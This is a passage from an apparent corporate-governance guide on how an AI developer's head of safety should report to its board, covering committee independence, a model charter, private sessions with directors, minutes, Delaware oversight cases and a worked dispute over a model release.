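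The functional line varies much less. In both publicly traded companies and financial services, 95 per cent of respondents report functionally to the board or its audit committee, compared with 85 per cent of all respondents. As Morrison notes in *Internal Audit Function* (2026), the survey's definition of functional reporting includes evaluating the chief audit executive and setting her pay, which is more than the 2024 standards give the board. But the survey asked only for the primary line, so a finance chief may still decide the bonuses of some of the 95 per cent. Audit heads who answer a survey by their own profession's research body may also work for companies that take internal audit more seriously than most.

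At Brightwater, the safety head could report administratively to any of four people.

The product chief is the worst choice for the head of AI safety to report to. He has promised customers a release date, his bonus may depend on meeting it, and bad news from the safety head is most likely to delay the release.

The head of research understands the head of AI safety's work better and may control the computing power she needs for tests. But his teams built the models she is testing, so she would be checking her own superior's work, like an auditor examining a treasury department that her superior runs. The European Commission's Code of Practice also keeps the executive who monitors risk out of research and product development. Under the OCC's rules, neither the product chief nor the head of research could oversee her if their departments counted as front line units, which they probably would.

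The **general counsel**, the company's chief lawyer, is a more serious candidate. The OCC does not ordinarily treat legal services as a front line unit, and the general counsel is not responsible for launching models. However, his job includes protecting the company from lawsuits. If a test shows that a model helps people break into hospital networks, he may want the head of AI safety to put as little as possible in writing, just when the directors need a full account. He also has limited power to make the research department hand over a model on time.

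The **chief executive** can do that with a phone call, and usually knows about a planned release before anyone else. He may also be the most eager for it. If the board controls the safety head's appointment, removal, review and pay, his remaining influence is mostly over small matters, and his authority is useful to her. He is the best choice for most developers. But if he also runs research, as a founder might, he is directly in charge of the work she checks, and the general counsel may be a better choice.

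### When the board is the management

Suppose that Brightwater is still a private company with five directors. The chief executive chairs the board, and his two co-founders, who run research and products, are also members. The other two are an investor and a retired professor. The safety head reports to the board, as the IIA recommends for a chief audit executive, but the chair decides when she gets onto the agenda. This arrangement lets her raise concerns with the investor and the professor, but it gives her hardly any protection, because the directors whose work she assesses hold three of the five votes on her dismissal.

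A committee of outside directors can solve much of this problem if it makes the decisions itself. If it only recommends that she stay, and the full board decides, the three founders will again have a vote.

Control by a shareholder is harder to deal with. The NYSE normally requires a majority of independent directors, but exempts companies in which one person or group holds more than half the votes. These companies still need an independent audit committee, but its members know that the controlling shareholder can replace them when their terms end. Brightwater could require a written public explanation whenever a committee member leaves early. This would make interference more embarrassing but would not prevent it.

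### What to copy from audit committees

The SEC's Rule 10A-3, issued under the Securities Exchange Act, defines independence for members of a listed company's audit committee. A member may not accept consulting, advisory or other such payments from the company, apart from fees for serving on the board and its committees, and may not be affiliated with the company or its subsidiaries. The committee may hire its own lawyers and other advisers when it thinks it needs them. The company must pay for them, and the committee decides how much funding is appropriate.

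A safety committee could adopt all of this with few changes. At Brightwater, the ban on consulting fees would exclude a professor who sits on the board and also earns $200,000 a year advising the research department. The ban would apply even if she were honest, because the head of research could end her contract.

The NYSE adds its own tests, such as a three-year wait before a former employee can count as independent. Some of them would be too weak for a safety committee. A director who is an executive at another company fails the test for business ties only if payments between the two companies exceed the greater of $1 million and 2 per cent of the other company's revenue. If a cloud computing provider has revenue of $200 billion, one of its executives could pass even if Brightwater paid the provider $3 billion a year. The board would still have to decide that the relationship was not material,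 but an AI developer should keep executives of its main suppliers off the committee.

The exchange also does not disqualify a director as independent for a large shareholding alone, because its concern is independence from management. That makes sense for accounting, where a large shareholder wants honest figures. On safety, however, a large shareholder may gain as much from an early release as the chief executive does. Excluding every shareholder would go too far, since directors often receive shares as part of their pay, but investors with large stakes should not make up a majority of the committee.

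The exchange's rules require every member of an audit committee to be financially literate, or to become so within a reasonable time after joining. At least one member must have expertise in accounting or financial management. The board judges whether members meet these requirements.

For a safety committee, literacy might mean being able to notice from a report on dangerous-ability tests that the testers had only two days, or that they used an early version of the model. Members would not need to know how to train a model. The expert member might have run such tests, or managed safety at a nuclear plant or a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses. Because experts on AI testing are scarce and often have ties to developers, a strict independence rule will exclude some of the best candidates. It is still better to keep the rule and hire advisers for the missing expertise, because an adviser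 with a conflict of interest can explain a test to the committee without voting on the safety head's pay.

However, money alone will not get the committee useful advice. An outside evaluator hired to repeat a test of the model's ability to break into computer networks needs the model, computing time and somebody to explain the original test. Rule 10A-3 did not need a provision for this, since an accounting adviser can usually work from documents. A safety committee's terms should therefore require the company to give the committee's advisers access as well as pay them, under the same security rules as the company's own testers.

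A young developer may not find enough suitable directors right away. It could follow the phase-in for companies going public, which calls for one independent committee member at the start, a majority within 90 days and a fully independent committee within a year. During the first year, the safety head should know which members are independent and be able to contact them separately.

### Audit committee or safety committee?

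A listed company could quickly give its head of safety a reporting line to the audit committee, which already exists and whose members are used to hearing things that executives would rather keep from them. But most of those members were chosen for their knowledge of accounts, and they are already busy. They may also meet too rarely. In the Internal Audit Foundation's survey, only 52 per cent of audit committees met more than four times a year, while a developer might release several models between two quarterly meetings.

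A dedicated safety committee could have members who understand the subject and can meet at two days' notice. But no general listing rule governs who sits on it. Unless the company sets its own rules, it could fill the committee with executives or admirers of the chief executive and still present it as oversight.

Separate committees, like those at banks, seem best for a large developer. Brightwater's safety head would report to a safety committee, and its head of safety assurance to the audit committee. This matters because the head of assurance may need to criticise directors too. If she finds that the safety committee approved a test plan without reading it, she should not have to report this only to the people who approved it. One director could sit on both committees so that each knows what the other has heard.

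A company with five directors probably cannot staff two good committees. One committee of three independent people, with safety as a separate item at every meeting, would work better than two committees with the same overworked members.

### Can anyone serve two superiors?

Henri Fayol, a French mining executive, argued in 1916 that an employee should take orders from only one superior. Otherwise, he thought, authority suffers and people no longer know whom to obey. Having a head of AI safety report to both the board and the chief executive seems to clearly violate this rule.

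Dual reporting could leave the safety head with conflicting demands. In June, Brightwater's chief executive asks her to put her whole team on an important customer's security questions, but the safety committee expects the team to spend the month testing whether the next model could help someone make a biological weapon. Either choice disappoints someone who matters to her career.

The charter can establish in advance that, on most questions, only one of the head of AI safety's two superiors can give her orders. Once the board committee has approved her work plan, the chief executive may ask the committee to change it but may not change it himself. Any dispute over the plan is then between him and the directors, who are in a much better position to refuse him than she is. The chief executive alone decides on her expenses and holidays.

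Fayol's objection is stronger when both superiors control the same thing. The 2024 internal audit standards are open to this objection because directors approve the function's objectives while executives set the pay of its head, who can hardly ignore the executives' wishes. Giving the committee the final decision on pay removes most of the conflict.

Another danger is that neither superior really supervises the head of AI safety. The chief executive may assume that a weak safety head is the committee's problem, while part-time directors assume that he would tell them if she were doing badly. They therefore need to share their assessments of her, and the committee should write one review each year after asking the chief executive for his comments.

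The board and the chief executive should also agree on what the safety head tells each of them. The IIA requires chief audit executives to coordinate their communications to the board with senior management, and suggests a chart of who receives which information and how often. It also expects that they will normally discuss disagreements with executives before going to the board, so that the board gets accurate facts and hears management's view. That is sensible for a safety head too, as long as she doesn't need permission to go to the board and can skip the discussion when a release is close.

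A company could avoid giving its head of AI safety two superiors by having her report only to the board. This is possible, since the Internal Audit Foundation found that 4 per cent of chief audit executives report to the board or its committee even for administration. But part-time directors can't easily get her the models and staff she needs, and if she is outside the management team, she may learn about a release from the press.

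### A model charter for the safety head

This charter assumes that Brightwater has an independent safety committee and that the safety head reports administratively to the chief executive. It also assumes that she no longer builds filters, approves releases or leads incident response.

| Subject | Safety committee | Chief executive | Safety head |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Charter** | Approves it and reviews it every year | Comments on the draft | Writes the draft |
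| **Work plan** | Approves the plan and any significant change | Comments, and may ask the committee for changes | Proposes the plan and reports any work she drops |
| **Budget and staff** | Approves the budget and discusses shortages every quarter | Provides the approved money and staff, and asks the committee before making cuts | Proposes a budget and explains what a cut would stop |
| **Appointment** | Interviews at least two candidates and decides; names a temporary head if the post is vacant | Organises the search and recommends a candidate | Helps to prepare possible successors |
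| **Removal** | Decides, after hearing both sides | May propose it in writing; may suspend her for suspected misconduct if he tells the committee the same day | May answer in person before the decision |
| **Performance review** | Sets objectives and writes the review | Gives written comments, which she can read | Assesses her own work |
| **Pay** | Approves salary, bonus and shares, none of them tied to sales or release dates | Makes a proposal | May ask the committee to reconsider |
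| **Records, people and models** | Settles disputes over access within two working days | Instructs staff to cooperate | Follows security rules and reports refusals and delays |
| **Contact with directors** | Receives her reports directly and meets her in private | May add comments, but may not edit or hold back a report | May contact any member at any time |
| **Outside advisers** | Hires them and decides what funding they need | Pays them and gives them access | May suggest advisers, but does not choose who reviews her work |
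| **Other duties** | Approves any new duty that might compromise her judgement | May propose new duties | Reports conflicts of interest |
| **Everyday administration** | Steps in only if it affects her independence | Handles expenses, leave and personnel procedures | Follows the same rules as other executives |

The chief executive's power to suspend the head of AI safety is the most debatable part of this division. A company has to be able to act at once if a senior employee is harassing staff or copying model weights to a private computer, and a board committee may take a day or two to meet. But a chief executive could abuse this power by suspending her just before a release. The committee should therefore be able to reverse the suspension, and her deputy should report to the directors while she is suspended.

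The two-day limit on disputes over access is a guess at what would be workable. A longer limit might be fine for old records but useless for a model the company plans to release within days. The board could also add a fixed term of office, a protected budget or reserved computing power.

The head of safety assurance could have much the same charter, with the audit committee in place of the safety committee. The limits on her other duties should be stricter, because she should take no part in the safety work. The safety head should have no say in her appointment, review or pay.

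## Running private sessions with directors

Brightwater's safety committee has approved a charter that lets it meet the safety head without other executives present. It still has to decide how often to meet her, who takes notes and what to tell the chief executive afterwards. Audit committees have been settling the same questions for more than twenty years.

### How often directors must meet the auditors

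American lawyers call a meeting without management an "executive session". The NYSE requires such sessions with internal auditors "periodically" and lets each company decide how often to hold them. The IIA also expects boards to meet the chief audit executive periodically without senior managers. In its guidance, it recommends at least one such meeting a year and describes quarterly meetings as a leading practice.

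Lawyers tend to recommend quarterly private sessions. According to Wachtell Lipton's *Audit Committee Guide* (2023), an audit committee should meet before the company files each quarterly or annual report, and afterwards meet separately with management, the external auditor and the internal auditors. The law firm also recommends private sessions with the chief compliance officer, whose job is closer to a safety head's. Federal sentencing guidelines can reduce a convicted company's penalty if its chief compliance officer has express authority to speak personally to the audit committee, promptly about possible crimes and at least once a year about the compliance programme.

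None of these rules covers a safety head, so Brightwater's committee has to write its own. It should promise only the sessions it will hold. Wachtell Lipton warns that if a charter calls for a review and the committee skips it, a court may treat the omission as evidence of carelessness.

### Put the session on every agenda

A separate NYSE rule requires non-management directors to meet regularly by themselves. The exchange wanted companies to schedule these meetings in advance, partly to prevent any "negative inference" from calling one. If directors met alone only in emergencies, a chief executive might reasonably think a private meeting meant they were about to fire him.

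The exchange wrote about directors' own meetings, but its reasoning applies at least as well to a head of AI safety. If she sees the committee alone only when she asks to, the request sounds like an accusation. The chief executive and anyone else who can see the committee's calendar will want to know what is wrong. She may put off asking until she is certain, and by then the model may be on sale. If a private session is on every agenda, she can use it to report a serious danger or make a minor complaint without anyone outside the room knowing which.

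Francis, Chryssikos and colleagues, in *10 Tips for Executive Sessions*, also suggest scheduling a session at every regular board meeting, whether or not anything is pressing. They note that some boards hold it midway through the meeting, or straight after an important discussion, instead of at the end. For Brightwater the end is probably the worst time, because directors with flights to catch will cut the last item short. The best time is right after the safety report, while directors still remember what the executives said about it.

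### Add sessions before releases and after incidents

Quarterly sessions are too far apart for a company that releases models every few weeks. A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows by how much.

Suppose the committee meets the safety head privately every 91 days, and a concern is equally likely to arise on any day between sessions. She then waits up to 91 days for the next session, and 45.5 days on average. If the company decides on the release 14 days after the concern arises, a session comes in time only if the concern arises in the last 14 days before it. The chance of that is 14 ÷ 91, or about 15 per cent. In the other 85 per cent of cases, the company decides before she next sees the directors alone.

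| Time between sessions | Average wait | Chance of a session within 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 182.5 days | 4% |
| 91 days | 45.5 days | 15% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 47% |
| 14 days | 7 days | 100% |

The real odds could be better if, for instance, the company schedules its release decisions just after committee meetings. They could also be worse, because testers often finish late. If the concern arises only five days before the decision, the chance under quarterly sessions falls to about 5 per cent. If directors want two days to read the evidence before they act, the 15 per cent falls to 13.

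Tying extra sessions to events makes more sense than meeting every fortnight, because part-time directors would soon tire of 26 sessions a year, most of them with no particular topic. Brightwater's committee could see the safety head alone two to seven days before any decision to release a new model or remove a safeguard, and within 48 hours of a serious incident. With eight such decisions and three incidents a year, it would hold 11 sessions on top of the four regular ones. At half an hour each, the 15 sessions would take each director seven and a half hours a year.

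The extra sessions before releases must be automatic. If the safety head has to request one, the request again amounts to an accusation. She should also decide which releases count, so that the product chief can't avoid a session by calling a new model an "update". The quarterly sessions remain useful for slow problems that may never seem urgent enough to delay a release, such as a testing team that loses one person every few months.

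Directors need to hear some news in less than two days. The IIA notes that chief audit executives and directors often talk between meetings, sometimes informally, and it wants them to have the board's agreement in advance on which issues should reach the board and how. At Brightwater, the safety head should have the committee chair's mobile number, and another member's number for when the chair can't be reached. An ordinary call can be as short as "The results look odd, and I'll know more on Thursday," but a formal dispute over a release needs a stricter procedure.

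### Clear the room

The members of Brightwater's safety committee are all independent, but several other people may attend its meetings. The chief executive may be there to answer questions, the product chief to present the release, and the general counsel to take the minutes. An investor may also have sent an observer.

Francis and colleagues recommend inviting the chief executive to the first part of a private session and then asking him to leave. This works well for safety too. The executives hear the safety head's report and respond to it. The chair then asks everyone but the committee members and the safety head to leave, so the directors can ask her what she thought of the response. Her own staff should leave too, since she may want to discuss whether one of them is up to the job.

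It is less obvious whether the person taking minutes should stay. TheCorporateCounsel.net's 2006 *Survey Results* included 79 answers on who left the room when an audit committee met privately. At 86 per cent of the companies, every employee left, including the corporate secretary. The secretary or another employee stayed to take minutes for the whole session at 3 per cent and for part of it at 11 per cent. The survey's example of a partial stay was an employee who attended the session with the internal auditors but left before the one with the outside auditor. That seems the wrong way round, because internal auditors have more to fear from a colleague's presence.

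The survey is old and small, and current advice doesn't settle the matter. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Are minutes of board meetings protected by privilege?* says American companies commonly have the general counsel, another company lawyer or an outside lawyer act as secretary. Business Law Today's *10 Tips for Board Meeting Minutes* advises that boards generally take no minutes in executive session, so that directors speak freely. In a safety head's private sessions, a committee member should keep the notes, because the general counsel works for the chief executive and may have to defend the release in court.

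Brightwater should also switch off any AI assistant that transcribes its meetings. Francis and colleagues advise against detailed transcripts, which can cause trouble in a lawsuit, and against discussing private sessions over an employer's email system. At an AI developer, some of the people whose work the safety head criticises may also be able to read what the assistant stores.

The head of safety assurance should have her own session with the audit committee, without the safety head. Wachtell Lipton suggests that audit committees meet privately with management, internal auditors and external auditors, and ask each how the others could do better. One director sits on both of Brightwater's committees and could ask the safety head whether the head of assurance understands the tests, and ask the head of assurance whether the safety head takes criticism well.

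### Ask set questions

A safety head can easily answer "no" when directors ask, "Is there anything you'd like to tell us?" If directors ask the same set questions at each session, she doesn't have to volunteer criticism of her colleagues, and they can compare her answers from one session to the next.

The NYSE requires audit committees to regularly review with the external auditor any limits on the auditor's work or access to information, and any significant disagreements with management. It says they may also want to ask about corrections that the auditor proposed and then dropped as too small to matter. Much of this also applies to a head of AI safety. The ten questions below are a suggestion, and the worrying answers given with them are invented.

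| Question | An answer that should worry the directors |
|---|---|
| What did you leave out of the report we have just read? | "The biology results. The product team thought they would confuse people." |
| Which tests did you plan but not finish? | "Two of them, but the last model passed both." |
| Did you test the version that customers will get? | "An earlier one. The changes since then were small." |
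| Who has asked you to change a finding or a threshold since we last met? | "Nobody had to. I know what will get through." |
| What would you do about this release if the decision were yours alone? | "It isn't my decision." |
| What have you asked for and not received? | "I've stopped asking." |
| Which safeguard do you trust least, and how would we find out that it had failed? | "A journalist would probably ring us." |
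| Who on your team disagrees with you, and about what? | "Nobody. We're completely aligned." |
| What happened about the problem you raised last time? | "Research says it's nearly fixed." (She gave the same answer in March.) |
| Has anyone spoken to you about what to say in this meeting? | "The chief executive and I went through my answers yesterday." |

Several of these answers may have innocent explanations. A small team may genuinely agree, and a late change to a model may be trivial. The directors should ask her how she knows. If she knows a changed model is safe because her team repeated the three most important tests overnight, she can say so in a sentence.

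The ten questions take half an hour at three minutes each. Before a release, the committee might spend most of that time on the tests and on what the head of AI safety would do herself, and leave staffing for the quarterly session. Members should take turns asking, and each should bring one question that isn't on the list, since she will soon know the list by heart.

### Write down enough, but not everything

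Lawyers disagree somewhat about how much detail minutes should include. For general discussions, Francis and colleagues would note only that the directors met and took no formal action. If the directors make a decision, the minutes should record the decision but not the debate. Perkins Coie, another law firm, recommends a high-level overview of the topics, but doesn't think minutes need to show how long each item took. Trotter, in *Memorializing Board and Committee Meetings*, warns that too much detail gives hostile readers more to misinterpret.

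Wachtell Lipton goes further, advising audit committees to keep minutes of executive sessions in which they discuss significant matters, and to record the time they spent and the documents they received. The minutes should show that the directors looked for the relevant information and considered it, because courts often treat minutes as the best record of what happened. The firm also recommends circulating drafts promptly; one Delaware judge called the habit of approving minutes months later "not confidence-inspiring".

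Brightwater can follow both kinds of advice by recording warnings in more detail than routine conversation. After an uneventful session, the note might read: "The committee met the head of safety without executives from 10.40 to 11.10. It took no formal action." After a warning, it might read: "The head of safety reported that her team had not finished testing whether the model could help someone grow a pathogen (document 14). The committee asked the chief executive for five more days of testing and will review the results on 12 May." The second note records the warning, the evidence and the response, but not which director was sceptical. The committee should keep the dangerous details in document 14, under the same security as other test results.

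Inviting a lawyer to a private session, as some boards do in the hope of keeping it secret, offers only limited protection. In a lawsuit, legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, but not the underlying facts. If a filter fails in one conversation out of fifty, that fact does not become privileged because the safety head mentioned it in front of the general counsel.

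When the committee does need legal advice, Francis and colleagues suggest that someone say so at the start, and that the lawyer announce when the legal part begins and ends and write separate minutes of it. Perkins Coie's *Board & Committee Meeting Minutes Best Practices* advises leaving specific legal advice out of the ordinary minutes, since outside auditors and others may read them and the company could lose attorney-client privilege. Francis and colleagues would keep the privileged minutes in the legal department's files. If the subject is the general counsel or the chief executive, an outside lawyer should give the advice and keep the record instead.

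### Tell the chief executive what he may know

The IIA advises chief audit executives to tell senior management about their private discussions with the board, unless that would be inappropriate, for example because the discussion concerned misconduct by a senior executive. Chief executives can't fix problems they haven't heard about, and they may know something that would change the board's assessment.

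Francis and colleagues recommend that one director deliver the feedback from an executive session, covering the general themes and any decisions without revealing who said what. This protects directors, since any of them could have made a given comment, but not a safety head who was the only employee in the room, because the chief executive will know where every theme came from.

Before the session ends, the chair should ask the head of AI safety what the committee may pass on. The committee should nearly always give the chief executive any facts about the model the same day, along with anything it wants him to do. It should normally keep private her opinions of colleagues and what she said she would do if the decision were hers, unless she has already told him. If she has described misconduct by an executive, the committee should tell that person nothing until it has taken advice. It should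 handle a complaint that the chief executive is blocking her access to a model the same way, because it also concerns his conduct.

### Follow up

Every request made in a session needs a named person responsible for it and a due date. If the committee asks for five more days of testing, the chair should check on the fifth day that the team got them. The next session should begin with any unfinished requests.

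The committee should also check whether the safety head has been treated worse since giving a warning. A chief executive who resents the warning may retaliate in less obvious ways than trying to fire her, such as leaving her out of a planning meeting or giving two of her testers to another team. The chair could call her a week after any serious warning, and check every six months whether her duties or staff have changed. Stradley Ronon's *Chancery Court Board Oversight Failures Over Alleged Workplace Sexual Misconduct* describes a lawsuit that alleged retaliation against a director who had repeatedly passed on reports of sexual assault to the rest of the board. The court refused to dismiss claims in that case.

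### What directors owe the company after a warning

If Brightwater is incorporated in Delaware, as many large American companies are, its directors have a duty of oversight named after *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of the state's Court of Chancery. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system that brings them appropriate information "in a timely manner", in the court's words as quoted by Mentzel and Barney. They must also respond to "red flags", the signs of serious trouble that the system may reveal. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing at either.

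Such suits are hard to win. The judge who decided *Caremark* called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", according to Ervine's *Duty of Oversight* (2026). Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) explains that shareholders have to show bad faith rather than just carelessness, meaning that the directors ignored red flags or knew they were not doing their jobs. But a director who loses may have to pay personally, because insurance and the company's liability waivers may not cover bad faith.

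The best-known case about a board's failure to set up a monitoring system is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. Blue Bell recalled all its products in 2015 after an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, killed three customers. Food Safety News' *The Blue Bell Ice Cream Listeria Outbreak and Its Fallout* (2019) lists the allegations that mattered most to the court: the board had no committee for food safety, no rule that managers must report on it, and no schedule for discussing it. The lawsuit also alleged that managers had received warnings from inspectors and outside auditors. The court let the lawsuit go ahead. The directors had argued that government inspectors already visited the plants, but Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*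 (2019) reports that the court did not consider this monitoring by the board.

The court also relied heavily on the fact that the board's minutes didn't mention the warnings. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2020) conclude that boards need to document that they discussed such risks and what they did about them. For Brightwater, holding a regular private session and keeping a short note of each warning would help on both counts.

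After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, shareholders' claims against Boeing's directors survived because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular safety reporting, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026). As part of the settlement, Boeing committed to an independent safety committee and put safety on the agenda of every board meeting. In January 2024 a door plug blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, and shareholders sued again. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed those claims in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026).

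The shareholders had argued that nearly every report to the board about manufacturing risks was a red flag that the directors ignored. The judge refused to treat thorough reporting as "evidence of disloyalty", as Wachtell Lipton (2026) recounts, and required a red flag to be similar enough to the accident that followed. This may somewhat reassure a director who worries that hearing from the safety head every few weeks will create a record that could be used to establish liability. Having no system at all is much riskier. In September 2025 the same court let claims proceed against former directors and officers of the bankrupt company Teligent over what the judge called "about as close to an utter failure" as it gets, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery allows another Caremark claim to proceed beyond motion*.

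The directors of Regions, an American bank, failed to get a case against them dismissed even though they had received a warning and discussed it. In November 2019 the bank's former deputy general counsel sent the board a draft complaint explaining why its overdraft fees were illegal. The directors hired a law firm to investigate, but the bank kept charging the fees until July 2021 and later paid $191 million to settle with a federal regulator. Weinstein, Richter and Ranga write in *Caremark Claim Survives Board’s Delay in Ending Illegal Practices* that the judge found it conceivable that the board had delayed on purpose while the bank looked for other revenue. Her ruling allowed the case to continue but did not decide whether the directors were liable.

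Courts have often declined to treat a whistleblower's complaint as a red flag. This complaint counted largely because the writer's job had been to identify legal risks and because he was specific. Ducayet and Armbruster point out in *When a Whistleblower Complaint Becomes a Board-Level “Red Flag”* that letters from legislators and enforcement action against other banks did not count on their own. A safety head's job is likewise to identify a particular kind of risk. If she tells the committee that a specific filter fails on a specific kind of request, the directors will find it hard to argue later that they had heard only vague worries.

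Directors don't have to agree with the head of AI safety when she warns them of a danger. They can ask for a second opinion, accept a different remedy, or decide that the danger is small and record their reasons. But they shouldn't commission a study and wait for it while the company keeps selling the product. Weinstein and colleagues advise boards to record what investigators found and what the company did about it, since heavily redacted minutes did little to help the Regions directors.

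The law helps less when a release is dangerous but legal. Weinstein and colleagues note that the risk of liability is higher when a company breaks the law, and the Regions case was about illegal fees. A warning that Brightwater is about to break a safety statute would therefore put far more pressure on its directors than a warning that a lawful model may help a criminal. Recent changes to Delaware law have also narrowed shareholders' access to company records, which may make it harder for them to learn of a warning.

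### Do private sessions breed distrust?

Francis and colleagues acknowledge that executive sessions can make managers very anxious. Brightwater's chief executive may feel that a subordinate is reporting on him behind his back, and may tell her less, which would leave her with less to report. She could also be wrong, or use the session to settle a score or win a bigger budget, and he wouldn't be there to correct her.

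Senior managers raise the same complaint about internal auditors. The IIA's *Governing the Internal Audit Function* (2024), a guide for chief audit executives, responds that auditors usually talk to management first, except when a sensitive matter involves a senior executive or management is trying to keep them away from something important. If the safety head does the same, little of what she tells the directors will surprise the chief executive. The committee should also hear his side before acting on a disputed fact, even if that means a ten-minute call the evening before a release.

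The committee should accept that private sessions will still cause some discomfort. If a chief executive objects to any private conversation between the directors and the safety head, that objection is a good reason to hold one.

### Keeping the session from becoming a formality

A session can also appear on every agenda and achieve nothing. In the 2006 survey, 69 per cent of 81 audit committees met privately at every meeting, but a respondent could have counted a two-minute exchange in a corridor. Whether private access makes auditors more candid is an empirical question, but such a short exchange is unlikely to have that effect. The safety head may also come to see the session as a courtesy, and the directors may come to hear "nothing to report" as good news.

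Brightwater's committee could set a minimum of 20 minutes for each session, even when nobody has anything urgent to discuss. Once a year it could count how many sessions led to a request, a correction or a change of plan. If 15 sessions in a row led to none of these, then probably either the directors are asking the wrong questions or the safety head has given up on them, though the safety programme may be in excellent shape. The head of safety assurance could help find out which by picking two or three problems from the testing team's records and checking whether the committee ever heard about them.

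## Handling a disagreement over a model release

Suppose Brightwater's safety head has told the directors in a private session that the next model isn't ready, and the chief executive wants to release it anyway. Internal auditors have two standards for disagreements like this, and neither gives them the power to block a decision.

### What auditors do when management won't act

Under Standard 8.1, a chief audit executive must give directors the facts when a dispute over an audit could affect her work. The directors then consider whether to intervene. The IIA expects them to discuss the disagreement with her and support her as necessary.

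Standard 11.5 covers risks that management has accepted but the auditor thinks exceed the organisation's risk appetite or tolerance, meaning how much risk it has decided it can bear. The State Internal Audit Advisory Board's *Lesson 13*, part of a course for auditors in Illinois, reproduces the full text of the standard.

At the refrigerator manufacturer, for example, auditors find that the sprinklers in the main warehouse don't work. The warehouse manager says the repair can wait for next year's budget. The chief audit executive first tries to agree on an earlier date with him, then raises the matter with senior executives. If they don't resolve it, she must take it to the board, which decides what to do about management. She may conclude that the manager has accepted the risk of a fire even if he never openly refuses, for example if he has promised the repair three times and done nothing.

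Under the standard, she is not responsible for resolving the risk, and she can't close the warehouse or order new sprinklers. If the directors listen and do nothing, she has still done everything the standard requires, even though the fire risk remains.

### Should the safety head have a veto?

A safety head with a veto could stop a release on a Sunday night without persuading anyone, while part-time directors might need two days to meet. Akash (2024), in *OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, proposed giving two senior safety officials at OpenAI a veto for cases where the chief executive thought a model was safe but one of them thought it might cause a catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, worried that the company's procedure treated decisions to proceed and decisions to halt alike. Halting should probably be easier, because a company can still release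 a delayed model but may be unable to undo the harm from releasing one too early, especially if it has published the weights.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, make a broader case for vetoes, although their subject is the military use of AI research. They argue that when a review can't block anything, everyone in a long chain of decisions can disclaim responsibility. In their simple model, a chain of *n* people enforces only α<sup>*n*−1</sup>/*n* of the total responsibility, where α is the chance that each person coordinates with the others. With their default values of α = 0.95 and *n* = 6, that comes to about 13 per cent. With a veto, the figure is 100 per cent, but they assumed that figure, so the calculation illustrates their argument without supporting it. Their list of safeguards is more useful: triggers defined in advance, a collective decision,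 a right of appeal, and protection against retaliation.

Brightwater's head of safety assurance should not have a veto over releases, mainly because she would then share responsibility for every release she let through. If she could have blocked a release in March, her September report on the decision to release would partly be about her own decision not to block it.

The safety head has less to lose, because she already can't give assurance on her own tests. But a veto would put more pressure on her findings, since a score just under the limit would spare everyone a confrontation. A commenter on Akash's post also pointed out that a company may choose a different sort of person for a post with a veto. The commenter considered someone who spots problems and has to persuade others better than someone who could block a release but doesn't spot them. At Brightwater the committee makes the appointment,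 which weakens this objection, though the chief executive still organises the search.

A veto also needs rules for overriding it. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggests that a company's directors might overrule an ethics board's binding decision if they can match the majority that made it. Mowshowitz observes that, in theory, whoever can overrule a decision is the one making it. If Brightwater's safety committee could lift the safety head's veto, the veto would in effect be a pause until the committee met.

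The best arrangement is probably to let the safety head put a release on hold and require the committee to decide within five working days. If the committee misses the deadline, the hold stays in place, so nobody can get a model released by keeping directors away from a meeting. Once the committee has decided, the safety head needs new evidence to impose another hold on the same model.

### Ten days to release

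Brightwater's charter lists four events that send a release to the committee:

- A test result reaches a threshold in the safety policy.
- The testers haven't finished a required test, or they tested a different version from the one customers will get.
- An executive refuses the safety head's request for more time or another safeguard.
- Someone ignores a hold or a condition of release.

One threshold concerns computer break-ins. If a model takes over a simulated company network in at least 20 per cent of attempts, Brightwater may not release it to the general public until tests show that its filters can stop skilled attackers from using that ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly bars the release of models above certain thresholds until the safeguards are sufficient.

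On Monday, day 1, the testers report that the new model took over the network in 7 of 25 attempts. The previous model did so once. The chief executive plans to release the new model on day 11. The safety head asks to wait until day 22 so that skilled people can attack the filters and her team can repeat the test on the final version.

**Day 2, Tuesday.** The chief executive refuses because customers are waiting and the financial quarter ends on day 20. She tells him that she is going to the committee, puts the release on hold and rings the chair.

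**Day 3, Wednesday.** The two of them write a joint statement of facts. NASA uses a similar procedure, called Formal Dissent, when someone thinks a decision is seriously wrong (NASA, 2020). The two sides must jointly write down the facts they agree on, along with each side's position, reasons and recommendation, and present them together to the next level of management.

At Brightwater, both sides agree on the test scores. They agree that the filters stopped 46 of 50 harmful requests in the company's own tests, and that nobody outside the company has attacked the filters. They also agree that waiting until day 22 would delay the release by 11 days, rather than the three weeks both had been talking about, because the first ten days of testing would happen before the planned date. They still disagree about whether the score was a fluke and whether the filters are good enough.

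**Day 4, Thursday.** The chief executive sends the committee his reply. He argues that 25 attempts are too few, that a real company would have staff fighting back, and that a competitor already sells a model with similar abilities. He expects the release to bring in $2 million a day, so the delay would postpone $22 million in sales.

The safety head answers the first point by noting that a model with a true success rate of 15 per cent would succeed at least seven times in 25 attempts only about 7 per cent of the time. She thinks a fluke is possible but unlikely. She has no good answer about the competitor, except that its filters may be better.

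**Day 8, Monday.** The directors have had the weekend to read both documents. They question the safety head and the chief executive together, then speak to the safety head alone. They have four options, which they can combine.

| Option | At Brightwater | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk | Release the model to everyone on day 11 | The company breaks its own policy the first time the policy costs it money |
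| Add conditions | Release it on day 11 to 40 security firms that Brightwater has vetted | Someone may loosen the conditions later without telling the committee |
| Delay | Wait until day 22 | The company misses its sales target, and the extra tests may find nothing |
| Commission outside testing | Have an independent team attack the filters for a week | Directors may use it to avoid making a decision |

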